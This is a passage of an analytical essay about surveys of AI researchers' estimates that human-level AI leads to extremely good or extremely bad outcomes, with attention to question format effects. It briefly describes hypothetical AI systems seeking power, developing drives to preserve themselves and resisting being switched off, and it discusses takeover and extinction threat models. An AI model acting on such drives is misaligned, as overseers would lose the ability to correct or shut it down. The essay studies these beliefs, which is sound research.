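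The model alone can't confirm the explanation, because an analyst can rewrite any pair of answers as a *T* and a *g*. Testing the explanation requires a separate measure of how powerful a researcher expects AI to be.

### What happens after HLMI

The five-outcome question is conditional on HLMI existing, so researchers with different values of *T* must disagree mainly about what happens afterwards. One possibility is an "intelligence explosion", an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. Machines that can design better machines might start a chain in which each generation builds its successor faster than the last.

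Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely a version of this argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was an "about even chance".

| Median probability in 2023 | 2 years after HLMI | 30 years after HLMI |
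|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans in all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical researcher thinks explosive progress is unlikely at first but likely within a generation. That belief should raise *T*, but apparently not by much. On average, respondents gave the two extremes a combined probability of only 32%, far below the 80% median for dramatically faster progress. Many must therefore think that even a technological explosion could leave humanity moderately better off, or no better off.

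Grace and colleagues didn't report whether respondents who found the argument convincing also assigned more probability to both extremes. Analysts could check this in the public data, because every respondent received the five-outcome question. If belief in AI's power raises both expectations, the convinced respondents should have a higher *T* than the others and about the same *g*. If they have a similar *T* and a lower *g*, the prospect of an intelligence explosion mostly makes people afraid.

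Changes over time don't fit the explanation well. The median answers about an intelligence explosion hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although the median for "extremely good" halved. Between 2022 and 2023, a fall in *T* alone would have cut the means for both extremes by the same proportion, but nearly all of the fall was in "extremely bad". Belief in AI's power may explain differences between researchers better than it explains changes across the whole field.

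There is more direct evidence about a less extreme harm. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic staff with American adults. The staff expected AI to be much more capable. More than half thought that by 2030 it could handle at least 80% of their work, compared with 5% of American workers. They also reported larger gains. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of American adults said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

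People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The staff presumably like AI, but they still drew a worrying conclusion from its power. However, unemployment follows fairly directly from machines doing people's work, while extinction would take many more steps.

### Who gives more to both extremes

Gender provides a clue that doesn't depend on anyone's stated view of AI's power. Grace and colleagues looked up the gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer of 369 randomly chosen respondents and 589 people who hadn't replied. Most of these characteristics were not associated with respondents' beliefs about HLMI. One exception was that women tended to give less extreme answers in both directions.

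In the model, that means women had a lower *T*. The affect heuristic can't easily produce this pattern, because a general liking or dislike of AI would move the two answers in opposite directions. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper gives no figures for the difference and a comparison within the sample of 369 would include fewer than 40 women. Women may also have been more reluctant to choose the ends of a scale, whatever the subject.

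Women in the field are not consistently less worried, either. In Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers, women were more likely than average to think an AI catastrophe plausible. Both results could be true, since a person can call something plausible and still give it a low probability.

Two other comparisons show the same pattern as gender. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher medians for both extremely good outcomes and extinction, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. Respondents who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave medians of 15% for "extremely good" and 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 10% and 5% for those who had thought less. This group appears to have a higher *T*, but the figures for "extremely good" are in doubt because the paper's tables conflict.

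### Frontier companies and universities

Interviews give the clearest account of why *T* might differ between researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked, or had worked, at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would make every other danger arrive faster, and one called it "a superset worry".

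Most researchers at frontier companies thought steady improvements would lead to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. All the company researchers reported regular discussions of AI that improves itself and said their employers encouraged them. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

The company researchers, who worked closest to the most advanced systems, expected more from them and also took the danger more seriously. The participants who expressed little concern were largely academics. Optimism alone doesn't explain this difference, because it should have made the company researchers worry less. Field and colleagues write that the divide goes beyond "optimism versus pessimism", and in the model it looks like a difference in *T*.

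These interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Ten of those came through referrals or through contacts from a training programme in AI safety, which probably made the group more worried than the profession as a whole. The interviewers also concentrated on automation, its risks and how to govern it, so the participants' fears are much better documented than their hopes for human flourishing.

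Employees of frontier AI companies expressed both expectations in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They fear that companies could automate AI research and so speed up progress. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing that progress, and they present the extra time as a way "to realize AI's potential".

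Some signatories added their own comments. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with "the potential for both immense benefit and immense risk". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and did not mention benefits. The two may well share a high *T* and differ in *g*. The joint statement is weak evidence of how any one signatory weighs benefits against harms, because it had to be acceptable to both optimists and pessimists to get many signatures, and a pessimist concedes little by signing a sentence about a better future.

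Ordinary users also often feel both hope and fear. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with users of its chatbot in 159 countries, in which hope and alarm tended to coexist within each person rather than divide people into camps. An Israeli lawyer who saved time by using AI to review contracts worried about losing the ability to read them unaided. But the interviewer, itself an AI, asked about both hopes and fears, so it is not surprising that many people described both.

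### If people and organisations set the pace

Some researchers reject the premise that would raise *T*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both tend to treat it like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They consider AI a "normal" technology, a category that includes important technologies such as electricity and the internet. Their view supports the explanation in one respect, because they too trace extreme hopes and extreme fears to a single belief, though they think that belief is wrong.

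In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues were surprised to find that some of the industry's strongest critics do the same.

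Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone who ignores bottlenecks may expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while someone who sees only the bottlenecks will reply that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs. They want to ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

Their chart shows that the simple version of the explanation is incomplete. A researcher's *T* depends both on how capable she expects AI to become and on how easily she thinks those capabilities turn into effects on the world. She can therefore be as impressed by AI as anyone at a frontier company and still assign most of her probability to the middle of the scale.

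It is less clear how much bottlenecks should lower *T*, because the five-outcome question is about the long run. If trials delay a cure by ten years, the cure still arrives. Similarly, a slower transformation could end up just as large. The typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey already expects some delay, giving explosive progress a 20% chance within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty.

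Bottlenecks could also change *g*. Delay gives people time to notice problems and build defences, which would make an extremely bad outcome less likely without ruling out an extremely good one. Kapoor and colleagues favour such preparation and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But the same obstacles may hold back benefits more than harms. For example, a company must wait for a regulator's approval before selling a new drug, a delay that a criminal with a new weapon wouldn't face.

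The disagreement depends partly on evidence about how well AI can do AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced in an open-ended research test, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, automated research will speed up progress less than the signatories of the July statement fear, and both extreme benefits and extreme harms should look less likely. If it closes, bottlenecks outside the laboratory will remain, but the technology will be advancing much faster.

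### Whether enthusiasm could raise *T*

Researchers' belief in AI's power may depend on their feelings as well as the evidence. A researcher who loves her field may find it easy to believe that it matters enormously, and it would matter enormously whether it saved civilisation or ended it. Her fondness would then raise her expectations of both extreme benefits and extreme harms, which the affect heuristic doesn't predict.

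In the 2025 interviews, participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies, so strong expectations may be a reason for working there as much as a result of it. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

University researchers face the opposite pressure. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject of an intelligence explosion risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at a frontier company thought academics feared losing funding. So a low *T* among academics isn't a neutral baseline either. Company researchers also gave a reason other than enthusiasm for a high *T*. One said that people inside the labs remember objections from a few years ago and have seen them turn out to be false.

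The AI Impacts survey offers only indirect evidence on whether a stake in the field raises *T*. Respondents in industry, who have more money at stake, gave "extremely good" a median probability of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics, but the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both groups. If a stake in the field raised *T*, the industry median for "extremely bad" should be higher, though industry includes many people who don't work at frontier companies. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. A long career doesn't seem to make people see their subject as more dangerous, but these researchers have also watched many promises about AI fail, which may have lowered their estimates.

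Enthusiasm might raise both *T* and *g*, in which case the assumption that they are independent fails. Dan is neither impressed by AI nor fond of it, and gives extreme benefits an 8% chance and extreme harms 12%. If he came to love AI and think it all-important, he might give Ana's answers, 64% and 16%, which would raise his hope eightfold and his fear by a third. In a group made up only of people like Dan and Ana, hope and fear would be perfectly correlated, even though enthusiasm had caused the whole difference.

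A positive correlation in the survey data would therefore fit either explanation, and an analyst would need a separate measure of enthusiasm to choose between them. The 2023 question about which rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic could serve as a rough measure. If enthusiasm raises *T*, respondents who wanted faster progress should give more probability to both extremes. If it mainly raises *g*, they should give more to "extremely good" and less to "extremely bad". But that second result would be hard to interpret, because people who already think a catastrophe is unlikely have a good reason to want faster progress even if they aren't enthusiastic about AI.

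## How the wording and layout of the question shape the numbers

A researcher with no idea what HLMI would do to humanity still has to divide 100% among five outcomes. The obvious choice is 20% each, which puts 40% on the two extremes together. That is above the survey's average of 32%, so she would seem to expect very powerful AI despite having no opinion. Some of the hope and fear in the answers could therefore come from the five-outcome format.

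### The drift towards equal shares

Partition dependence is the tendency of estimates to drift towards an equal split among the possibilities a question lists or brings to mind. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) demonstrated it in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* by describing one event in two ways. Some people estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings all seven days to mind. An equal split gives 1/2 for the first wording and 1/7 for the second.

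In the experiment that included this question, 94 people estimated the chances of three such events. Of those who read the wording that suggested a list, 49% gave the equal-split answer for that list, compared with 19% of those who read the yes-or-no wording. To test whether list wordings lower every estimate, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 other people how likely it was that the warmest day would fall on a weekday. Weekdays are five of the seven days, and the list wording raised the average estimate from 61% to 72%.

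Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated these experiments with 603 Americans. They also repeated one that gave people some evidence. Participants learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants, then read part of a recommendation letter for one of them, "K.T.", and estimated her chances of an offer.

How strong the drift is can be worked out from their averages. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe a judged probability as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal share. With *n* possibilities and a weight *w* on the equal share:

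answer = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × 1/*n*

If two groups have the same beliefs on average, the difference between their answers is *w* times the difference between their equal shares. For the Sunday question, the answers differ by 5.3 points and the equal shares by 35.7 points, so *w* is about 0.15.

| Event | Equal share: yes-or-no, list | Average answer: yes-or-no, list | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
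| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50%, 14% | 32%, 27% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a league of seven teams | 50%, 14% | 28%, 25% | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 50%, 3% | 20%, 18% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 57%, 67% | 0.47 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50%, 10% | 60%, 48% | 0.31 |

The drift was real but uneven, since it was too small to distinguish from chance for IBM and the evidence for Michigan depended on the statistical test. In the original research, people were also more likely to bet on a company's shares after a yes-or-no description (23%) than after a list description (11%). Ding and Feldman found no such effect, with 21% and 24% taking the bet, respectively. They call the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the result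 as mixed.

The AI Impacts survey prints a list of possibilities, which these experiments only implied, and requires a number for each item. This is closer to the procedure that Fox and Clemen (2005) studied in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, in which analysts often list events that together cover every possibility and ask an expert for the probability of each. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's answers were biased towards an equal split. They think people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they believe. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

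AI researchers' knowledge of today's systems may therefore offer them only partial protection.

### What the form can't explain

The two ends of the scale are laid out the same way, so the layout can't explain why researchers gave "extremely good" 23% on average and "extremely bad" only 9%. That difference must come from the researchers' own views. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, also far below the 20% that an even split across the five outcomes would give.

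The formula limits how far any one researcher can have drifted. With five options, the equal share contributes *w* × 20 points to every answer, and the researcher's belief can't contribute less than zero. A researcher who gives any option 5% therefore has a *w* of at most 0.25, and one who gives any option 1% has a *w* of at most 0.05. The 36% of respondents who gave zero to at least one extreme haven't drifted at all.

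The figure of 64% who gave weight to both extremes is more vulnerable to this drift. A researcher who thinks extinction is impossible but drifts with a *w* of only 0.05 will write 1% and be counted in that group. The finding that 48% of net optimists gave "extremely bad" at least 5% is more robust, because a researcher who privately thought the chance was zero would need a *w* of 0.25 to reach that answer. Only two of the five questions in the replication produced a drift that large.

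### Asking about extinction directly

The survey also asked about extinction separately, without a list of outcomes. Near the end, each respondent received one of three versions of the question at random. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant limited the cause to humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the other limited the period to the next 100 years. The table gives the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues, with the five-outcome question for comparison.

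| Question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" in the five-outcome question | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The loss-of-control question should have produced the lowest numbers or close to them, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Instead, its median was twice that of the broadest question in both 2022 and 2023, perhaps because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture. The doubling exaggerates the difference, as medians of round-number answers can. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was 51% for the loss-of-control question and 47% for the broadest one. This gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the narrower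 question produced lower answers, as it logically should have.

The averages differ more. Grace and colleagues report a mean of 9% for "extremely bad", while their chart shows a mean of about 16% for the broadest direct question. Both figures come from the same pool of people in the same sitting, and the direct question should, if anything, give the lower number, because "extremely bad" covers every terrible outcome, including extinction. Unlike the direct question, the five-outcome question also asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. A person's overall estimate of extinction from AI must lie between her estimates for a world with HLMI and a world without it, so it can exceed the first only if she thinks AI is more likely to cause extinction without HLMI.

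Partition dependence would explain the gap. The equal share is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 20% for a question with five options. If researchers had the same beliefs and gave the equal share the same weight *w* on both questions, this 30-point difference would produce the 7-point gap between the averages. That makes *w* about 0.24, well within the range of the replication. The average underlying belief would then be about 5.5% for "extremely bad" and 24% for "extremely good".

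On these assumptions, the five-outcome form raises the total weight on extremes only slightly, from 29% without the drift to 32% with it. It raises "extremely bad" by more than half, because the 5.5% it would get without the drift is far below the equal share of 20%, and it barely changes "extremely good". The form would therefore make researchers look more evenly torn between hope and fear than they are.

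But *w* can't be the same for everybody. With a *w* of 0.24, nobody could answer less than 12% on the direct question, yet at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. Their *w* is at most 0.10, so the gap between the averages must come largely from respondents with higher answers. Some of them may write 50% to mean that they have no idea. If about a quarter of respondents gave 20% when they saw five options and 50% when they saw only one, that alone would produce the gap. The public data would show how many people gave 20% to all five outcomes, and what those people answered on extinction.

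The wording could also account for some of the gap. A researcher who expects benevolent machines to take over the world and run it well could count that as permanent disempowerment on the direct question, but as "on balance good" on the five-outcome question. A researcher who thinks a weaker AI might kill everyone before HLMI arrives should also give a higher answer to the direct question, because the five-outcome question excludes that possibility. Respondents also reach the direct question late, after spending most of the survey thinking about AI's consequences.

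### Percentages and odds

Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting project on threats to humanity, found a much larger effect in 2023. They asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Some gave a percentage. Others first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, gives the medians as 5% for the percentage format and 1 in 15 million for the odds format, a 750,000-fold difference. The median answer in odds was also fifty times lower than the chance of being killed by lightning given in the examples.

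The typical answer given as a percentage was 5%, the same as the researchers' median. If these respondents would typically answer 1 in 15 million on a different form, the researchers' 5% might not be very informative either.

Grace replied to this worry in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. She adds that many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were serious estimates while the 5% answers stood for minuscule numbers. She concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers probably stand for tiny fractions, but these don't affect the median.

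Her argument works well against rounding, but less well against the possibility that people have no settled number in mind and build one from cues in the question. The college graduates who answered 5% presumably weren't rounding up from one in a million either. A scale from 0 to 100 makes 5 seem small, and reading a paragraph about lightning first makes one in a million seem ordinary.

Grace adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the odds format to be more accurate. The second point matters because the examples were all rare events, which suggests that extinction is rare too, and that is the point in dispute. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in ten may find the odds format as misleading as Grace's critics find percentages.

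Her last reply is that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave somewhat higher estimates. If better prompting reliably produced tiny numbers, they should have come across such comparisons and lowered their estimates. This is the weakest of her replies, since people may think about a risk because it already worries them.

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives reason to doubt their suggestion that expertise and quantitative training may make researchers less susceptible to these effects than the college graduates. Researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. When asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance, they put it 17 years away, but when asked for probabilities for fixed years, their answers implied 34 years.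 Adding an example about biased AI to a question on safety research, however, made no detectable difference.

The problem came up again with a newer panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the 2023 study. Bouchard objected that the panelists had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, when even the "slow" scenario described very capable machines. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, answered that the question asked only which scenario would match best. Murphy attributed the 750,000-fold difference to the difficulty of measuring small probabilities rather than to wording in general, and wrote in November 2025 that the panel would include tests of both framing and answer format.

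No comparable experiment exists for estimates of extreme benefits. If examples of rare events made researchers more cautious about anything unfamiliar, their probabilities for rapid growth in human flourishing might also drop sharply. Far fewer people would then give at least 5% to both extremes. The share giving both more than 0% could rise, since someone who now writes 0% could write "1 in a million".

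### How good is "extremely good"?

The survey gives one example for each end of the scale, but the examples are not equally extreme. Human extinction is permanent, and nothing worse could happen to humanity except, perhaps, endless suffering. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" is much easier to achieve. A respondent could reasonably think it describes the twentieth century, when people in most countries came to live far longer and healthier lives. A good outcome as extreme as extinction would be something like a permanent end to disease and poverty.

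A researcher who expects HLMI to bring several decades of strong medical progress might put 40% on "extremely good", while a colleague with the same expectations might call that outcome "on balance good" because she compares it with extinction. The lower bar for "extremely good" probably raises the total weight on extremes, with all of the increase on the hopeful side. Some of the gap between the 23% for "extremely good" and the 9% for "extremely bad" may therefore reflect the examples in the question rather than optimism about AI.

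The "extremely bad" category is also vague. Grace and colleagues note that answers about it were close to those on extinction or disempowerment, which might mean that most respondents had such outcomes in mind. In the FAQ, Grace is less sure, because some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments and, in her experience, AI researchers more often worry about things other than extinction. The similar answers aren't enough to establish which outcomes respondents had in mind, because the format alone may have moved the averages by 7 points.

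Experts seem to give literal extinction a lower probability. In the 2023 forecasting project, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The group was small, and the margin of error ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

### A survey that could measure the effect

AI Impacts already gives different respondents different versions of many questions, so it could test the layout in the same way. One group would get the present form. A second would get the same labels for the two extremes with only "neither" between them, and a third would get those labels with five options between them. A fourth group would answer a separate question about each extreme, including a direct question on flourishing to match the existing ones on extinction.

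If researchers drift with a *w* of 0.24, the averages should be higher with fewer options. If they don't drift, every row of the table should look like the second row.

| Version | Equal share | Expected "extremely good" | Expected "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven options | 14% | 22% | 8% |
| Five options, as now | 20% | 23% | 9% |
| Three options | 33% | 26% | 12% |
| Separate yes-or-no questions | 50% | 30% | 16% |

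With a sample as large as the 2023 one, about 675 people would see each version. If answers on "extremely bad" have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance would typically shift the difference between two versions by less than one point, so the survey could easily detect the predicted change.

The order of the questions should also vary at random, with half of the group that gets separate questions starting with flourishing and half with extinction. If researchers who think about extinction first give flourishing a lower probability, that would be the affect heuristic at work. The 2023 data already allow a cruder version of this test. According to AI Impacts, a random half of respondents considered dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the five-outcome question, so an analyst could check whether they gave lower probabilities to "extremely good" than the other half did.

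Some respondents should answer in odds, with examples ranging from the throw of a die to a lightning strike so that the list doesn't suggest how large the answer should be. Letting people give a range instead of a single number would be less useful, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that ranges also shift towards an equal share for each option. Answers to the separate questions would also give a correlation between hope and fear that needs no correction for a fixed total.

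## What moves a researcher's estimate

Wording can shift an estimate, but some researchers may also be forming theirs for the first time as they answer. Grace and colleagues report a median completion time of 16 minutes for the 2023 survey, and respondents spent much of that time predicting when machines would reach various milestones. Someone who had never estimated the probability of human extinction had perhaps a minute to do so.

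A researcher could arrive at an estimate in four ways. She could turn her feeling about AI into a percentage, or imagine how events might unfold and judge the probability of each step. If she has no idea, she could spread 100% roughly evenly across the possible outcomes. Or she could repeat a number she has heard. We should expect different answers depending on which method researchers use.

| Where the number comes from | Hope and fear | People who have thought little | What would change the answer |
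|---|---|---|---|
| A feeling about AI | More of one means less of the other | Much hope and little fear, or the reverse | Anything that makes AI more or less likeable |
| Reasoning through scenarios | Both rise if the scenarios depend on very powerful AI | Scattered answers, since they have no scenarios ready | Evidence about one of the steps |
| Ignorance | Both lie near an equal share | About 20% for each of five outcomes, or 50% for a yes-or-no question | A different list of options |
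| A borrowed figure | Fear follows a well-known figure, and hope has none to follow | The well-known figure | A new figure in the news |

One person can combine them. She might remember hearing 10%, for instance, and lower it to 5% because she likes her field.

### Working through the steps

Reasoning through scenarios would deserve the most trust. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out several chains of events a researcher could follow. In one, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, nobody works out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and the systems are capable enough to gain the power to achieve their goals.

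The probability of the whole chain is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second if the first happens, times the chance of the third if the first two happen. If each step has a 50% chance, the result is 12.5%. At 30% it is under 3%, and at 80% it is 51%. So researchers who disagree moderately about each step can disagree widely about the outcome. An estimate of 5% corresponds to about 37% for each step.

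The 2023 survey covered one such step. Grace and colleagues asked about 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. Someone who gives it 25%, and thinks such systems would cause a catastrophe one time in five, arrives at a 5% chance of catastrophe. The typical answers are therefore consistent, though respondents may not have derived one from the other.

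Other results suggest that many respondents did not reach their estimates by adding up scenarios. The median was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI in general, which includes it. Respondents also read a summary of one of the main arguments, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Respondents that year rated it as more important and harder than those in 2016 had, but the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both years.

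AI Impacts may already have better evidence. According to its FAQ, the team developing the survey had test respondents talk aloud about what the questions meant and how they were thinking about their answers. The team did this to improve the wording, but the same method could show how often researchers think through a chain of events before giving a number.

### Researchers who have thought about it

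Respondents to the survey rated how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five options ran from "very little", for people who couldn't remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", but the next option down, "a lot", was for people who had thought enough to have their own views. According to the appendix from Grace and colleagues, 1,113 respondents chose one of the top two options and 621 chose one of the bottom two.

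| Median probability | Had thought more | Had thought less |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 12% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment (separate question) | 9% | 5% |

The other appendix table on prior thought conflicts with these medians, probably because two of its numbers are swapped. It reports that, among people who had thought more, 41% gave "extremely good" more than a 10% chance and 71% gave "extremely bad" more than a 10% chance. The two tables agree if those percentages are switched and "more than 10%" means "at least 10%". The corrected table would also fit the overall figure of 38% for "extremely bad", since 41% of one group and 34% of the other would have given it at least a 10% chance. Only the raw data can confirm the error.

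On that reading, people who have thought more about the subject consider both extremes slightly more likely, which a general like or dislike of AI can't easily explain. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about AI because they are already concerned. That would explain the higher estimate for extinction but not the one for flourishing. A fascination with powerful machines could explain both.

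Ignorance explains little of this. If it explained much, the people who had thought least would be closest to an equal split of 20% per outcome. But their five medians differ from 20% by a total of 43 points, compared with 30 points for people who had thought more. On the question about extinction, an equal split would be 50%, and the people who had thought least gave 5%. Some of the highest answers may still come from people who had no idea, but the typical answer does not reflect that kind of ignorance.

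### Figures in circulation

People who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%, but they may have picked up their numbers from others. In 2026 such numbers would have been hard for a researcher to avoid. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists several from people in the field in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together.

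An estimate can easily lose its conditions as people repeat it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives the percentage in its headline but no time period. The same number appears in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, where Neel Nanda of DeepMind called a chance of at least 10% "ridiculously high".

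*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey's extinction question. Language models learn from text that people have written, so their answers are a rough guide to the figures in that text. The result suggests that 10% has become a common estimate, but it doesn't show whether researchers take their own estimates from such text.

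The timing of the surveys is evidence that researchers did not get their 5% by repeating a published figure. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey had found an average of 18% for the worst outcome, but when AI Impacts first asked the five-outcome question in 2016, the median answer was 5%. The 2016 survey was then widely publicized, and AI Impacts writes that it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. If researchers had been repeating its figure, the median in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey should have been about 5%, but it was 2%.

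Borrowing could still keep an estimate from changing once people know it. AI Impacts linked to earlier surveys in its 2023 invitation, so respondents could have looked up the 5% figure before answering. The newest usable answers are from 2023, so they can't reflect any effect of figures that public statements have made familiar since then.

### Two pictures of AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closer to explaining why researchers differ, because Severin Field asked participants what they believed about AI as well as how much it worried them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety.

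Participants rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One safety term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Among participants, 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But 43% were that unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", a central idea in machine learning theory, so some of the gap between the safety term and logistic regression comes from how specialised the terms were.

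Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can simply switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) fairly well or well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

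Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature, but the evidence for that is modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. Most of that correlation could come from the difference between safety researchers and the other respondents. The safety researchers scored about 1.75 points lower on that belief. If they also rated their familiarity two points higher, and familiarity varied about as much as the belief did, the difference between the groups alone would give a correlation of about −0.21. The survey can't show that reading the safety literature would make an academic more worried.

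Beliefs about the technology mattered at least as much. People who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were more likely to say that others overstate the risks (correlation 0.33). We would expect this if people reasoned from scenarios, but they could also pick the timeline that suits their existing level of worry.

People who agreed that some AI systems may have a welfare that humans should care about were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks (−0.24), which is also hard to explain if the worry comes from a general dislike of AI. The same ten or so safety researchers may account for much of this link too, since they agreed more strongly than the others that AI welfare may matter. Field didn't ask about benefits, so it's unknown whether the people who see AI as an agent also expect more good from it.

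### When people hear the arguments

If an estimate rests on reasoning, new arguments should move it. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, an audience heard one side at length. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

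Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. The survey used the AI Impacts question on extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but most people chose the same range both times.

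| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
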